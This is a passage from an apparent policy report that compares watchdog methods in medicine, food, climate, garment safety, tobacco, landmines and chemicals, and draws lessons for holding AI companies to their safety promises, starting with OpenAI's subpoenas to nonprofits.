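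In August 2025, after seeing how much evidence OpenAI wanted, a judge said the court was reconsidering its earlier permission to investigate Musk's attempt to buy the company. *OpenAI Denied Discovery On Musk's Buy Offer, Meta's Role* (Koenig, 2025) reports that a magistrate judge then blocked further requests about the bid and Meta's involvement, at least temporarily. This weakened OpenAI's grounds for questioning the nonprofits, but it wasn't a finding that the subpoenas were abusive. OpenAI served another subpoena on the Future of Life Institute on 2 October. Encode refused to hand over any documents, saying Musk didn't fund it, and OpenAI hadn't replied by 10 October. OpenAI won the trial against Musk in 2026.

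Even a subpoena that produces no documents can be expensive. James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, told Field that complying and fighting would both lead to large legal fees. Encode found lawyers who worked for free, which Calvin thought had saved it thousands or tens of thousands of dollars. A bill of $20,000 would have taken more than a quarter of the Midas Project's 2024 income. Johnston tried to buy legal insurance afterwards, but every insurer turned him down, at least one explicitly because of the dispute between OpenAI and Musk. A group without insurance may hesitate to publish an accusation it believes but would struggle to defend in court.

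The subpoenas also hurt OpenAI's reputation, including among its own staff. Joshua Achiam, its head of mission alignment, wrote publicly that "this doesn't seem great" and that the company shouldn't become "a frightening power instead of a virtuous one". He acknowledged that he might be risking his career by saying so.

### More constructive responses

Companies are often more cooperative than this. Some have answered the Future of Life Institute's survey or corrected their entries in the transparency index. OpenAI rewrote its whistleblowing policy after a nonprofit sent it suggestions, but another company answered the same campaign with a cease-and-desist letter. Public corrections are especially useful because anyone can check them.

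Private meetings have a more mixed record. The San Francisco Foundation asked to meet with OpenAI to learn about its planned restructuring. According to Bell, the company's representatives didn't answer the foundation's questions at the meeting.

OpenAI's commission on its philanthropy achieved more. Its members, who included the labour organiser Dolores Huerta, held forums across California and heard from community groups. Their proposals weren't binding, but OpenAI adopted the one for a $50 million community fund, which paid for PICO's grant. The commission also wanted a clearer separation between OpenAI's charitable mission and its commercial interests, but OpenAI has made less progress on this, since the boards of the charity and the company still overlap almost completely. Not For Private Gain (2026) similarly found that the charity had made some progress on its philanthropy but showed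 early signs of not supervising the company closely enough.

Critics can also be constructive. Calvin called the subpoena episode the most stressful period of his career, but also said that some of OpenAI's safety research deserved praise.

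## Rankings and pledge trackers in medicine, food and climate

Watchdogs in other industries were ranking companies and tracking their promises long before anyone graded an AI developer. Like the groups that publish AI scorecards, they can't fine a company or enter its premises, so they rely on publicity. Some have done this long enough for researchers to have some evidence about whether it works.

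### How the Access to Medicine Index works

The Access to Medicine Foundation, a Dutch nonprofit, ranks 20 of the world's largest drug companies on what they do to get their products to people in poorer countries. It published its first index in 2008 and its tenth in November 2026. Its *Annual Report 2025* (2026) lists its funders as the British and Dutch governments, three charitable foundations (Gates, Helmsley and Wellcome) and two investment firms. None is a drug company, though the investment firms may well own shares in some.

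The Access to Medicine Foundation's *Methodology for the 2026 Access to Medicine Index* (2025) sets out 29 indicators in three groups. Six cover how a company is governed and count for 15% of the score. Six cover research and count for 30%. Seventeen cover how products reach patients, including pricing, licensing and supply, and count for 55%.

Each index takes about two years. The staff first review the old indicators and consult more than 80 outsiders, including the companies. A committee of outside experts then approves the new method, which the foundation publishes about a year before the results so companies know what they will be asked. The companies submit their data, much of it unpublished. The researchers compare it with public sources such as trial registries and send back questions, but they can't inspect a company's files, so they depend heavily on what the company tells them.

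The foundation also checks the spread of scores on each indicator. If nearly every company does well on one, the foundation makes it harder or drops it. For 2026 it dropped an indicator on whether companies had built access to medicine into their corporate strategy, because so many had made progress on it. This stops the index from becoming too easy but makes scores harder to compare over time, since a company could improve and still get the same score.

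Novartis came first in the Access to Medicine Foundation's 2026 *Index ranking* with 3.86 out of 5, followed by GSK with 3.73. AbbVie came last with 1.29, as it had in 2024. Johnson & Johnson fell from joint fifth to 13th, while Bayer and Roche each rose five places. Some differences in rank mean very little, since only 0.02 points separate 17th place from 19th.

Investors are the main audience with any power over the companies. By the end of 2025, 147 of them, together managing more than $22 trillion, had signed up to the foundation's investor programme. The foundation gives them a briefing on each company and notes for meetings with its executives, so a fund manager who owns Pfizer shares can ask about a specific weakness. The $22 trillion covers everything these investors manage, and signing doesn't oblige them to sell shares in a company that ranks badly. The foundation also met representatives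 of all 20 companies in early 2025 to review their results.

### Whether the index gets medicines to patients

The best result the Access to Medicine Foundation can point to is the growth in access plans, which set out how a new medicine will reach people in poorer countries. The foundation's *2026 Access to Medicine Index* (2026) found that 69% of projects in late-stage development had one, up from less than a fifth in 2018. The quality of these plans varies a lot. Among projects on non-communicable diseases that had a plan, 43% had one that covered only registering the product, which does nothing to make it affordable.

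The rise in the percentage also overstates the gain for patients. ČT24's *Velké farmaceutické společnosti ztrácejí ze zřetele nejchudší pacienty světa* reports that the companies now have far fewer medicines in development, and that projects on neglected tropical diseases have fallen to a third of their 2018 peak. Suppose a company has plans for 4 of its 20 projects, or 20%. If it cuts down to 10 projects and has plans for 7, its share rises to 70%, but it has only three more plans than before.

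It is also unclear whether the index caused the improvement. The foundation's annual report lists recent steps by companies under the heading "Company actions driven by our work", but most entries show only that a step matched an earlier recommendation in the index. Takeda, for example, announced that it would launch its dengue vaccine in India, which it might have done anyway to make money.

Independent evidence is scarce and concerns the companies' programmes more than the index. The best study is a randomised trial in Kenya by Rockers, Laing and colleagues (2019) of Novartis Access, which offered medicines for chronic diseases at about $1 per treatment per month. The researchers randomly chose which of eight counties would get the programme first. After about a year, clinics in those counties were more likely to stock two of the medicines, but the researchers found no significant effect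 on the availability of the programme's medicines as a whole, on which medicines patients had at home, or on what patients paid for them. A programme can therefore look very good in a ranking and do little for patients. The Access to Medicine Foundation's *Pharmaceutical companies are showing what's possible on access to medicine* acknowledges that limited detail in companies' reports makes their impact hard to assess.

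### Counting cage-free eggs

Animal welfare groups chose a much simpler target. Since 2005, and especially since 2015, they have persuaded food companies to pledge to switch entirely to cage-free eggs by a set year. Two public trackers follow these pledges. ChickenWatch covers pledges worldwide and supplies the data for reports by the Open Wing Alliance, a coalition of animal charities founded in 2016. EggTrack, run by the charity Compassion in World Farming, published its first report in September 2017 (Perishable News, *Egg Track*, 2017). Coefficient Giving, which also funds AI safety work, has paid for much of the campaigning behind these pledges.

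The figures differ a great deal depending on the deadline and the list of companies.

| Tracker | Pledges counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| ChickenWatch, July 2025 | Due by the end of 2024 | 92% met |
| ChickenWatch, February 2026 | Due by the end of 2025 | 64% met |
| EggTrack, latest edition | Due in 2025 | 48% of 415 met |
| EggTrack, latest edition | All 852 pledges tracked | 85% average progress |

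The first figure comes from Sarfas (2025), *Global Cage-Free Egg Fulfillment Rate Jumps to 92%*, the second from Faunalytics' *Tactics In Practice*, and the other two from Footprint's *Egg challenge not quite cracked*.

The fall from 92% to 64% is worse than it looks, because the second figure includes all the older pledges. Ethical Marketing News' *New Report* (2025) counts 1,147 companies with deadlines up to 2024. If each made one pledge and 93% had kept it by February, that is about 1,070 pledges met. Faunalytics says that just over 1,000 more were due in 2025. For the overall rate to be 64%, companies can have met only about a third of those. EggTrack's 48% is higher, perhaps because it follows larger and more prominent companies. Both rates are far below what the Open Wing Alliance expected in its *Cage-Free Egg Fulfillment Report* (2022), which was that companies would meet every pledge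 due by 2025 on time.

The two trackers also treat non-reporting differently. ChickenWatch lists each pledge as fulfilled, reporting or not reporting, and only the first counts as a success. EggTrack's average seems to leave out companies that don't report. In 2023 that average was 75%, but only 71% of pledges had any reported progress, according to Compassion in World Farming's *EggTrack 2023 celebrates continued cage-free progress* (2024). If the companies that didn't report had made no progress, the true average would have been about 54%. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) made that assumption when it compared supermarkets. This probably understates some companies' progress, but it gives them a good reason to report.

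Both trackers rely mainly on what companies announce. Campaigners sometimes check with a supplier or see an outside audit, but nobody routinely visits the farms. ChickenWatch's percentages also count each promise equally, however many hens it covers, so a small café chain that keeps its promise can offset a national supermarket that doesn't.

### What campaigners do about a missed deadline

Campaigners usually start by talking to the company. They ask for a new timetable with yearly targets, and some offer to introduce it to cage-free suppliers. If the company stalls, they name it in public. The Humane League's *The Open Wing Alliance Releases Fair And Fowl 2025 Report* (2025) describes the alliance's annual ranking, which sorts companies into "Early Birds" and "Bad Eggs". Wicked Leeks' *Cracking progress on cage-free eggs while others fall fowl of commitments* reports that Radisson Hotels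 was among the "Bad Eggs" because it had made little progress and had removed its 2025 deadline.

The next step is a pressure campaign, which can include protests, newspaper adverts, shareholder resolutions and undercover investigations. A Humane League employee explains in *Cage-free in the US* that the group enforces pledges with the same kinds of campaign that won them. If the company still resists, campaigners may pressure its suppliers or business customers. Faunalytics says experienced campaigners regard this as one of the most dependable tactics.

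Even a successful campaign may win only another promise. Ahold Delhaize, the fourth-largest grocery chain in the United States, had postponed its 2025 deadline. After a campaign against it, the company committed to a new deadline of 2032.

Other companies have weakened or dropped their pledges. Compassion in World Farming found that companies had pushed back the deadlines of 61 pledges, removed the deadlines of 29 and withdrawn 50. Together these make up about one in six of the pledges it tracks. The changes were easy to spot because the original pledges named a year.

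### Evidence that the pledges changed farms

Cage-free pledges, though not the trackers that monitor them, have better evidence behind them than the medicine index does. In *The Impact of Corporate Social Responsibility on Animal Welfare Standards*, Mendez and Peacock (2023) compared each of 44 countries with itself from 2006 to 2018, accounting for cage bans and bird flu outbreaks. Each extra pledge was associated with a rise of 0.035 percentage points in the share of hens living cage-free (plausible range 0.01 to 0.06). At that rate, the 16 new pledges Canadian companies made in 2017 would mean a rise of 0.56 points, or nearly 147,000 hens.

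Mendez and Peacock have only moderate confidence in this result because countries where companies make many pledges may differ in other ways. They also disclose a link between their employer and The Humane League. The study can't separate the effect of making a pledge from the effect of monitoring it, so it can't show how many companies would have kept their pledges without a tracker.

In the United States, the share of hens living cage-free rose from 6% in 2015 to 46%. Ten states have restricted cages or the sale of eggs from caged hens, so the increase isn't due to the pledges alone.

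The same movement has had much less success with the Better Chicken Commitment, which covers chickens raised for meat. Companies that sign it promise more space, better housing, less painful slaughter, slower-growing breeds and outside audits. By February 2026, they had met 6% of the pledges due by the end of 2025, and 76% of the companies with such deadlines had published nothing about their progress. Faunalytics gives several reasons, including that the campaign is newer and that slower-growing birds cost more. Five requirements are also harder to check than one, and a company can truthfully report progress on the cheaper ones while ignoring the breed requirement.

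### Climate targets and plans

Climate groups track promises that take much longer to keep. Two research organisations, Climate Analytics and NewClimate Institute, run the Climate Action Tracker, which has rated governments since 2009 with money from foundations and the German government. It rates a country's targets and existing policies separately. In November 2025 it estimated that existing policies would lead to about 2.6°C of warming by 2100, compared with about 1.9°C if governments met all their promises, including net-zero targets. The 0.7°C difference is a rough measure of how much warming governments would avoid by keeping promises they haven't yet backed with policies.

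The Net Zero Tracker, which four research groups launched in 2021, covers companies as well as governments. Its staff read public documents to see whether a target has an interim date, covers emissions from suppliers and customers, comes with a plan, and limits the use of offsets, which are payments for cutting emissions elsewhere. In its June 2023 review, 929 of the world's 2,000 largest listed companies had net-zero targets. Most of these companies had a number and a date, usually 2050, by which time the executives who set the target will have retired. Only about 4% of the targets met the minimum standards of a United Nations-backed campaign.

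There is little independent evidence that either tracker has reduced emissions. The Climate Action Tracker's estimate of warming under existing policies was about 3.6°C in 2015 and has since fallen by around a degree, but cheaper solar panels and batteries probably explain far more of this fall than any rating does.

### How InfluenceMap scores lobbying

InfluenceMap, a London nonprofit founded in 2015 and funded mainly by foundations, assesses whether companies support the laws needed to meet climate goals. Its analysts gather evidence from a company's website, social media posts, consultation responses, financial reports and letters to officials, some obtained through freedom of information requests. They sort this evidence by topic, such as carbon taxes or vehicle standards, and score each piece from −2 for opposing a policy to +2 for strongly supporting it. They score against either the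 government's proposal or the measures needed to meet the goal, according to climate science.

Suppose an oil company praises the Paris climate agreement on its website (+2) and its chief executive calls for sensible regulation (+1). The company also writes to ministers against a carbon tax (−2) and opposes stricter vehicle standards in a consultation (−2). The average is −0.25, which is about 44 on a scale from 0 to 100. Its general statements alone would score 88, and its positions on specific laws alone would score 0. The difference between these two scores shows how far the company's lobbying departs from its public image.

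InfluenceMap also scores the trade associations a company belongs to, because a company can avoid openly opposing a law while its association lobbies against it. The score excludes topics on which InfluenceMap has no evidence, but a separate measure shows how actively the company lobbies. Readers can therefore tell a company that never mentions climate policy from one that lobbies hard for it.

In 2022 InfluenceMap examined more than 3,400 public messages from five large oil companies. About 60% contained at least one green claim, while the companies planned to devote about 12% of that year's capital spending to low-carbon activities. In 2023 InfluenceMap compared the net-zero pledges of nearly 300 large companies with their lobbying and judged that 58% of the companies were at risk of "net zero greenwash".

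Large investors use InfluenceMap's scores when they press companies to change their lobbying. In 2019 Shell left an American refiners' association over the association's climate positions, after investors had pushed Shell to review its memberships. InfluenceMap was only one of several influences on those investors.

An AI watchdog could use the same method to score what a company says about regulation on its blog separately from what it writes to legislators about a bill such as SB 53.

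### How companies respond to bad ratings

Chatterji and Toffel (2010), in *How Firms Respond to Being Rated*, tested whether a poor rating makes a company behave better, using environmental ratings from KLD, an American agency that advised ethical investors. KLD had rated about 650 companies for years, then greatly expanded its list in the early 2000s. The newly added companies hadn't asked for a rating, so the expansion worked a little like an experiment. Chatterji and Toffel compared several hundred companies' toxic emissions, which factories must report to the US government, before and after the expansion.

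Companies that got a poor first rating later improved more than companies that got a better one or none. The response was strongest in heavily regulated industries and among companies that could make cheap improvements. This is encouraging for anyone who rates AI companies, because those companies can also make some cheap improvements, such as publishing a whistleblowing policy. But it also suggests that a bad grade is unlikely to make a company delay a valuable model.

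The study is limited because KLD didn't assign poor ratings at random, and the worst polluters may have had the most room to improve anyway. The government also already measured emissions, whereas an AI company can raise many of its scores just by publishing more. No one could yet repeat the study for AI, because the AI Safety Index covers only nine companies. Meta rose and xAI fell after both had received low grades, which is about what one would expect if the grades had no effect.

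### Why raters disagree

A bad rating is easier to ignore if another rater gives a good one. *Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) compared six agencies that rate companies on environmental, social and governance issues. The correlations between pairs of agencies' scores ranged from 0.38 to 0.71 and averaged 0.54, where 1 would mean the scores moved together perfectly and 0 that they were unrelated. The average was lowest for governance, at 0.30.

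The researchers sorted the agencies' 709 indicators into 64 categories to find out where the disagreement came from. Differences in measurement explained 56% of it. For example, one agency might judge how a company treats its workers by how many leave, and another by how many sue. A further 38% came from scope, as when one agency counts lobbying and another doesn't. The remaining 6% came from how much weight the agencies gave each category. The researchers also found that an agency that rated a company highly in one category tended to rate it highly in others, so analysts' general impressions may influence their scores.

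AI raters have so far agreed more closely than corporate raters. Across the five companies that all three scored, the correlations are 0.93 between the AI Safety Index and the transparency index, 0.87 between the AI Safety Index and SaferAI, and 0.68 between SaferAI and the transparency index. But five companies are far too few for reliable correlations, and the three raters share much of their evidence. If AI ratings resemble corporate ones, arguing about weights is mostly a waste of time, and raters would do more good by publishing exactly what they measured, so that readers could see why two scores differ.

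### Which AI promises could be tracked like eggs

The cage-free pledge had a number (100%), a date, a product people could see, and a buyer who could make producers change. Few AI promises have more than two of these advantages.

| Promise | Number | Date | Can outsiders see the result? | Is there a buyer pushing for it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cage-free eggs | 100% | Often 2025 | Yes for boxed eggs, less so for ingredients | Yes, food companies |
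| Publish a safety framework (Seoul) | One document | February 2025 | Yes | Hardly |
| Don't deploy a model that lies in over 50% of test cases (xAI) | 50% | Every release | Yes, by running the test | No |
| 20% of compute for one safety team (OpenAI) | 20% | Within four years | No | No |
| Protect model weights (White House) | None | None | No | Possibly, business customers |

Visibility seems to affect progress on cage-free egg pledges. Footprint reports that Sodexo's British and Irish business was 99% cage-free for eggs in their shells but only 59% for products such as liquid egg, which diners never see. Most AI safety work is similarly hidden from customers, who can't tell from a chatbot's answers, for example, how well its developer protects the model's weights.

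AI promises also go out of date faster than food pledges. "Cage-free" has meant much the same thing for 20 years, so leading American restaurants and convenience stores could take six and a half years on average to keep their pledges and still be judged by the original wording. A test that was hard for AI models two years ago may now be useless. A good AI promise therefore needs a short deadline, or a rule for replacing the test when it becomes too easy.

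The biggest difference between cage-free pledges and AI pledges is who made them. Supermarkets, restaurants and food manufacturers made most of the cage-free pledges, and egg farmers changed because their customers required it. AI watchdogs have mostly asked for promises from developers, who, like the egg farmers, are the suppliers. They could also ask the hospitals, banks and government departments that buy AI. For example, a hospital group could promise that from January 2028 it will renew contracts only for models that outside biologists tested before release. After that date, a tracker could count how many hospitals had kept the promise.

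Buyers of AI have less choice than buyers of eggs. A supermarket can usually find another farm, but only a few companies make the most capable models, and a hospital may have built its software around one of them. A purchasing pledge would probably work only if many large buyers made it together, or if at least one leading developer already met the pledge's standard.

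## Inspections, opened archives and treaty monitoring in other fields

Drug company rankings and egg trackers rely on publicity. Monitors in a few other fields have also been backed by a contract, a court order or a treaty. The chemical industry, by contrast, monitored itself.

### A contract between clothing brands and unions

In April 2013 the Rana Plaza building near Dhaka collapsed, killing at least 1,138 people, most of whom made clothes for export. Within weeks, more than 40 clothing companies signed the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh with two global union federations and several Bangladeshi unions. Four labour rights groups signed only as witnesses, according to the Clean Clothes Campaign's *The History behind the Bangladesh Fire and Safety Accord* (2013).

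The *Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh* (2013) bound the brands, not the factories. Each brand had to require its suppliers to accept inspections and finish repairs by a set date. A supplier that refused would get a warning and then lose the brand's orders. According to the RMG Sustainability Council, which now runs the inspections, factories that won't take part become ineligible to supply any participating company. A factory might find it cheaper to lose one customer than to install sprinklers, but rarely cheaper to lose every participating customer.

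The chief inspector could not work for a brand, union or factory. A committee with three union seats, three company seats and a neutral chair from the International Labour Organization hired the inspector but could not interfere with inspections or reports without clear evidence of misconduct or incompetence. The inspector had to write each report within two weeks and publish it within six. Workers could complain in confidence and refuse to enter a building they reasonably thought unsafe. Brands also had to make factories that closed for repairs keep paying their workers for up to six months, because a worker who reported a crack in the wall might otherwise have lost her wages.

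The brands paid for the programme in proportion to how much they bought from Bangladesh, up to $500,000 a year each. If the programme cost $7 million a year, for example, no brand would pay more than about 7% of it. No single brand paid enough to win lenient reports by threatening to leave.

Under the agreement, anyone could read the list of factories and their inspection reports, but which brand bought from which factory stayed secret, so a shopper who read about a dangerous factory couldn't tell whose shirts it made.

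### Taking brands to arbitration

A union that thought a brand was breaking the agreement could complain to the committee, which had 21 days to decide. Either side could then appeal to binding arbitration, and courts in the brand's home country could enforce the result.

The global unions brought two such cases at the Permanent Court of Arbitration in The Hague. In one, they argued that a brand had not made its factories fix hazards in time or ensured that they could afford the repairs, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Global unions reach US$2.3 million Bangladesh Accord settlement with multinational brand*. The brand settled in January 2018 for $2.3 million. IndustriALL's *Global unions reach US$2.3 million Bangladesh Accord settlement with multinational brand* (2018) reports that $2 million of this was for repairs at more than 150 factories, an average of at most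 about $13,000 each. The unions had settled the other case a month earlier.

The settlements show that the unions could enforce the contract, but only with free representation from a law firm. The larger settlement also kept the brand's name secret, so other customers and investors could not act on it.

### What the inspections achieved

| Date | Progress on repairs | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | About 20% of 54,432 problems fixed; inspectors had verified just over 2,500 repairs | Ethical Trading Initiative |
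| 2018 | About 84% of problems fixed | Devex's *5 years after Rana Plaza, worker safety has improved* |
| 2023 | 140,000 of 170,000 problems fixed (82%) | International Accord |
| September 2026 | 297,126 problems found so far; average progress 81% | International Accord |

Progress was slow in the first two years. Since 2018 the rate has stayed just above 80%, but repairs can continue without raising it because inspectors keep finding new problems. The rate is also a poor measure of how dangerous the remaining problems are. A factory that fixed nine blocked exits but left one overloaded column could report 90%.

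The number of lives the agreement saved is harder to estimate. Devex quotes a Clean Clothes Campaign estimate that about 40 workers died in safety-related incidents at garment factories in the five years after Rana Plaza. But disasters on the scale of Rana Plaza are rare, so five years without another would not be surprising even if nothing had changed. The repairs are better evidence, because working fire doors make a building safer even if it never catches fire.

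A rival scheme makes it harder to credit the unions' role. North American retailers set up the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety without unions as contractual partners. According to Devex, the Alliance reported fixing 90% of problems and dropped 168 suppliers, while the Accord dropped 96. Both schemes inspected factories and cut off those that refused repairs, which may explain most of the results. However, the Alliance closed in 2018, while the Accord's successors are still inspecting.

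The two schemes and the government's own left between 800 and 1,000 factories outside the two main trade bodies uninspected, according to The Financial Express' *Multinational renovation push after Rana plaza tragedy*. The Accord's inspectors began with fire, electrical and structural safety. When they did trial inspections of boilers at 20 factories between 2018 and 2020, they found serious hazards there too. Labour campaigners had wider concerns, such as workers' freedom to form unions, which the complaints system did not cover until 2023, as Just Style reported.

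### Keeping the agreement alive

The first Accord lasted five years. In 2018 more than 190 brands signed a second, which included a plan to hand the work to a national body. The RMG Sustainability Council took over in June 2020, with factory owners on its board alongside brands and unions. This gave local industry a stake in the programme, but also let factory owners influence how the council inspects their factories.

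Further agreements followed in 2021 and 2023, and the latest runs for three years, then renews automatically for another three, according to the International Accord's *Bangladesh Safety Agreement*. By September 2026, a record 300 brands had signed, and the International Accord covered more than 2,000 factories in Bangladesh and Pakistan.

Brands can still leave when an agreement ends. Four brands that buy from Pakistan, including Hugo Boss and LPP, said they wouldn't sign the version that took effect there in January 2026, according to IndustriALL's *Brands and trade unions renew Pakistan Accord* (2026). Large customers can discourage brands from leaving by requiring them to sign. Scott Nova, a labour rights campaigner, told a US Senate committee that Duke, Penn State, Georgetown and the US Marine Corps required brands making their clothing in Bangladesh to sign the original Accord.

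### Opening the tobacco companies' files

Tobacco researchers got their best evidence from leaks and lawsuits. In 1994 Stanton Glantz, a professor at the University of California, San Francisco, received about 4,000 pages of the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson's internal papers from an anonymous sender. He and his colleagues analysed them in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* the following year. The company's top lawyer had written in 1963 that nicotine was addictive, yet in 1994 the heads of seven tobacco companies told Congress under oath that they didn't believe it was.

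Lawsuits produced far more. US states sued the companies to recover the cost of treating smokers, and Minnesota, which sued in 1994, prioritized getting documents. The companies claimed many were confidential communications with lawyers. The judge ordered them to hand over tens of thousands of these anyway, because he found evidence that the companies had used lawyers to conceal fraud.

Minnesota's settlement with the tobacco companies in May 1998 made them open their files to the public in a depository in Minneapolis, whereas documents from a lawsuit normally go into storage when the parties settle. That November, a settlement with 46 other states required the companies to put documents online. The University of California, San Francisco built a permanent, searchable archive, which now holds more than 14 million documents.

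Researchers used the files to show that the companies had planned to create doubt about the science, studied how to attract young smokers and paid experts who appeared independent. In 2000 a World Health Organization committee used the files to document how companies had tried to undermine the WHO's work on tobacco. In 2006 a US federal judge relied heavily on internal documents when she ruled that the companies had deceived the public for decades.

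The archive's weakness is that millions of people had died from smoking before the public could read what the companies knew. The archive is still a useful precedent for AI, because California's lawyers could ask for a similar one as part of any settlement with OpenAI.

### Scoring governments on tobacco lobbying

The documents helped persuade governments to include Article 5.3 in the WHO's tobacco treaty. The article requires members to protect health policy from the tobacco industry's interests, and the Global Tobacco Industry Interference Index tracks whether they do. The index covered 33 countries in 2019 and 100 in 2025, and it now appears every two years, according to Tobacco Tactics' *UK Tobacco Industry Interference Index*.

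For the Global Tobacco Index, civil society groups in each country use public information to answer 20 questions under seven headings, including the tobacco industry's part in making policy, unnecessary meetings with officials, and conflicts of interest. Lower scores are better. The British team read lobbying records, registers of interest and the answers to hundreds of freedom of information requests, and gave the UK 45 out of 100, down from 48 in 2023, according to Tobacco Tactics' *Launch of UK Tobacco Industry Interference Index 2025* (2025).

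STOP (2025), a tobacco industry watchdog, reported that scores on a global index of tobacco industry interference got worse in 46 countries in 2025. New Zealand fell from second place to 53rd. Indian Weekender's *NZ Sees Sharpest Fall In Global Tobacco Interference Index* quotes the New Zealand minister Casey Costello as replying that the industry had no involvement in the government's health policies.

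Comparisons between countries are less reliable than a country's own trend. A hundred teams do the scoring, and a team that can't get official records may miss some interference. The report also covered just over five years of events for the ten new countries but only two years for the rest, according to the Global Tobacco Index, so more events could count against the new countries.

An AI version could similarly track how often ministers meet AI companies, whether they publish the minutes, and how many officials leave to work for a developer. But tobacco watchdogs can measure governments against a treaty that requires them to limit their dealings with the industry. No such treaty exists for AI, and regulators need AI companies' technical help far more than health ministries need advice from cigarette makers.

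### Checking a treaty on landmines

The Mine Ban Treaty of 1997 bans the use, production, stockpiling and transfer of antipersonnel mines. Members must report each year on their stockpiles and mined land, but the treaty created no permanent inspection body. The International Campaign to Ban Landmines, a coalition of nonprofits, partly makes up for this with its yearly Landmine Monitor.

The Monitor's researchers compare governments' treaty reports with news coverage, official statements, casualty records and information from people who clear mines, and sometimes visit affected areas. Editors combine their work into country profiles and a global report. They publish early casualty figures and revise them as more records arrive, as Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor's *Preliminary Global Casualty Data* (2026) explains. The 2026 report also includes photographs that researchers traced to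 places in Iran and that suggest US forces scattered antivehicle mines there, according to Common Dreams' *Global Landmine Ban Treaty Faces Greatest Threat in Decades as Casualties Surge* (2026). This wouldn't breach the treaty, which doesn't ban antivehicle mines and which the United States never joined.

Governments can use the Monitor to question each other and decide where to fund clearance. Its editors presented the 2025 report at a UNIDIR (2025) press conference on 1 December, the day member states began their annual meeting in Geneva. Diplomats therefore had the same recent list of alleged violations, and a government on the list had to answer to other governments as well as campaigners.

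Mines and other leftover explosives killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, the most since 2020, according to Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026). Myanmar had 1,891 casualties and Syria 1,602, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026). Neither country has joined the treaty, and together they account for half of the total, so the rise isn't a simple measure of whether members are keeping their promises. Syria's casualties rose mainly because people were returning home to land that was already mined.

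The first withdrawals from the treaty came in December 2025, when Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left. Finland and Poland followed in early 2026. All five cited the threat from Russia, according to the Arms Control Association's *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*. Poland plans to acquire almost 15 million mines, according to The National's *Landmine casualties hit five-year high as refugees return to Syria* (2026). The Monitor can still count those mines, but it can't accuse Poland of breaking a treaty it has left.

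The treaty requires six months' notice to withdraw and does not let a country at war leave until the fighting ends. Ukraine tried to suspend the treaty instead, and the Monitor concluded that this was unlawful and that Ukraine was violating the ban by using and producing mines.

The notice period gave other governments time to object before the five withdrawals took effect. AI companies' safety frameworks have no equivalent. SB 53 lets a developer publish a material change up to 30 days after making it, so outsiders may not learn that a developer has dropped a promise until after the change takes effect.

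### Responsible Care

The American chemical industry created Responsible Care in 1989, five years after a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands. Public confidence in the industry was collapsing, and people who lived far from a plant didn't distinguish between chemical companies. The Chemical Manufacturers Association therefore required all its members to follow six codes covering more than 100 practices.

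The codes specified which procedures companies should have, but not how much pollution they should cut. A company could arguably meet the requirement for "ongoing reduction" of waste by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed itself, and its chief executive signed the result. By 2000 the association had not expelled any member for breaking the codes.

*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) tested whether the programme's members cut their pollution faster than other chemical companies. It used the Toxics Release Inventory, a public database of the toxic emissions that factories must report by law. The data covered 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. Of these companies, 130 were members in 1990 and 160 were members by 1996.

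They weighted each chemical by how toxic it was, so a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. To compare large and small facilities fairly, they estimated how much a facility of a given size and type would normally emit. A facility that emitted 130 units when the estimate was 100 counted as dirtier than its peers.

Members were dirtier than their peers to begin with, and King and Lenox found no evidence that they improved faster. Members improved more slowly in one type of analysis, but the difference was not statistically significant in a stricter one that compared each company or facility with itself over time. Few companies joined or left after 1990, so the stricter analysis was based on few changes in membership. Members may also have looked worse because they reported their emissions more honestly. The results therefore give good reason to doubt that the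 programme reduced pollution, but are only weak evidence that it increased it.

Total toxic emissions in the industry fell by nearly half over the period. Anyone who looked only at members would have seen a large improvement and might have credited the programme.

King and Lenox argue that membership worked partly as insurance. A company with a poor record could join, look the same as responsible companies and face less pressure to improve. Neither other members nor outsiders could easily expose it. They contrast this with American nuclear power, where an industry body assessed its members' plants with the backing of a government regulator. The body twice gave the regulator its assessment of a plant, and in one case the regulator ordered a shutdown.

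Responsible Care may have done more to prevent accidents than to reduce pollution. Members' plants had fewer accidents than comparable plants between 1988 and 2001, although estimates of the difference vary widely. A stronger effect on accidents is plausible because an explosion can destroy a company's own plant, while much of the harm from pollution falls on other people.

The industry's spokesman replied in the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) that the programme had since replaced its codes with a modern management system. King later reported more favourable results in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*. He found, for example, that members had become more likely to use management systems that reduced toxic waste.

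From 2005 members also had to get certificates from outside auditors. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared 821 plants between 1996 and 2010 and found no clear effect of this change on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic) found no significant effect on accidents either. The AI audits that Illinois will require from 2028 and that the White House accord promises could have the same weakness, because confirming that a company has a procedure doesn't show that the procedure makes anyone safer.

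### How the four compare

| | Access | Sanction | Funding | Can outsiders measure the harm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bangladesh Accord | Inspectors enter factories | Factories lose orders; brands face arbitration | Brands, by volume | Mostly, since engineers can check a column or a fire door |
| Tobacco monitoring | Internal files, through courts and leaks; public records for the index | Damages and settlements; publicity for the index | Mainly public money, settlements and charities | Yes, but disease takes decades |
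| Landmine Monitor | Public records and some field visits | Criticism from other governments | Mainly governments and charities | Yes, though many casualties go unrecorded |
| Responsible Care before 2005 | Companies assessed themselves | Expulsion, in theory | Member companies | Yes for emissions, because the law required reports |

Companies paid for both the Accord and Responsible Care, so industry money doesn't explain the difference in results. The Accord's funders had agreed in advance to an inspector they couldn't overrule and to penalties for ignoring the findings. A measurable harm isn't enough by itself either. The government was already publishing chemical companies' emissions, but Responsible Care attached no penalty to them.

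### What an AI equivalent would need

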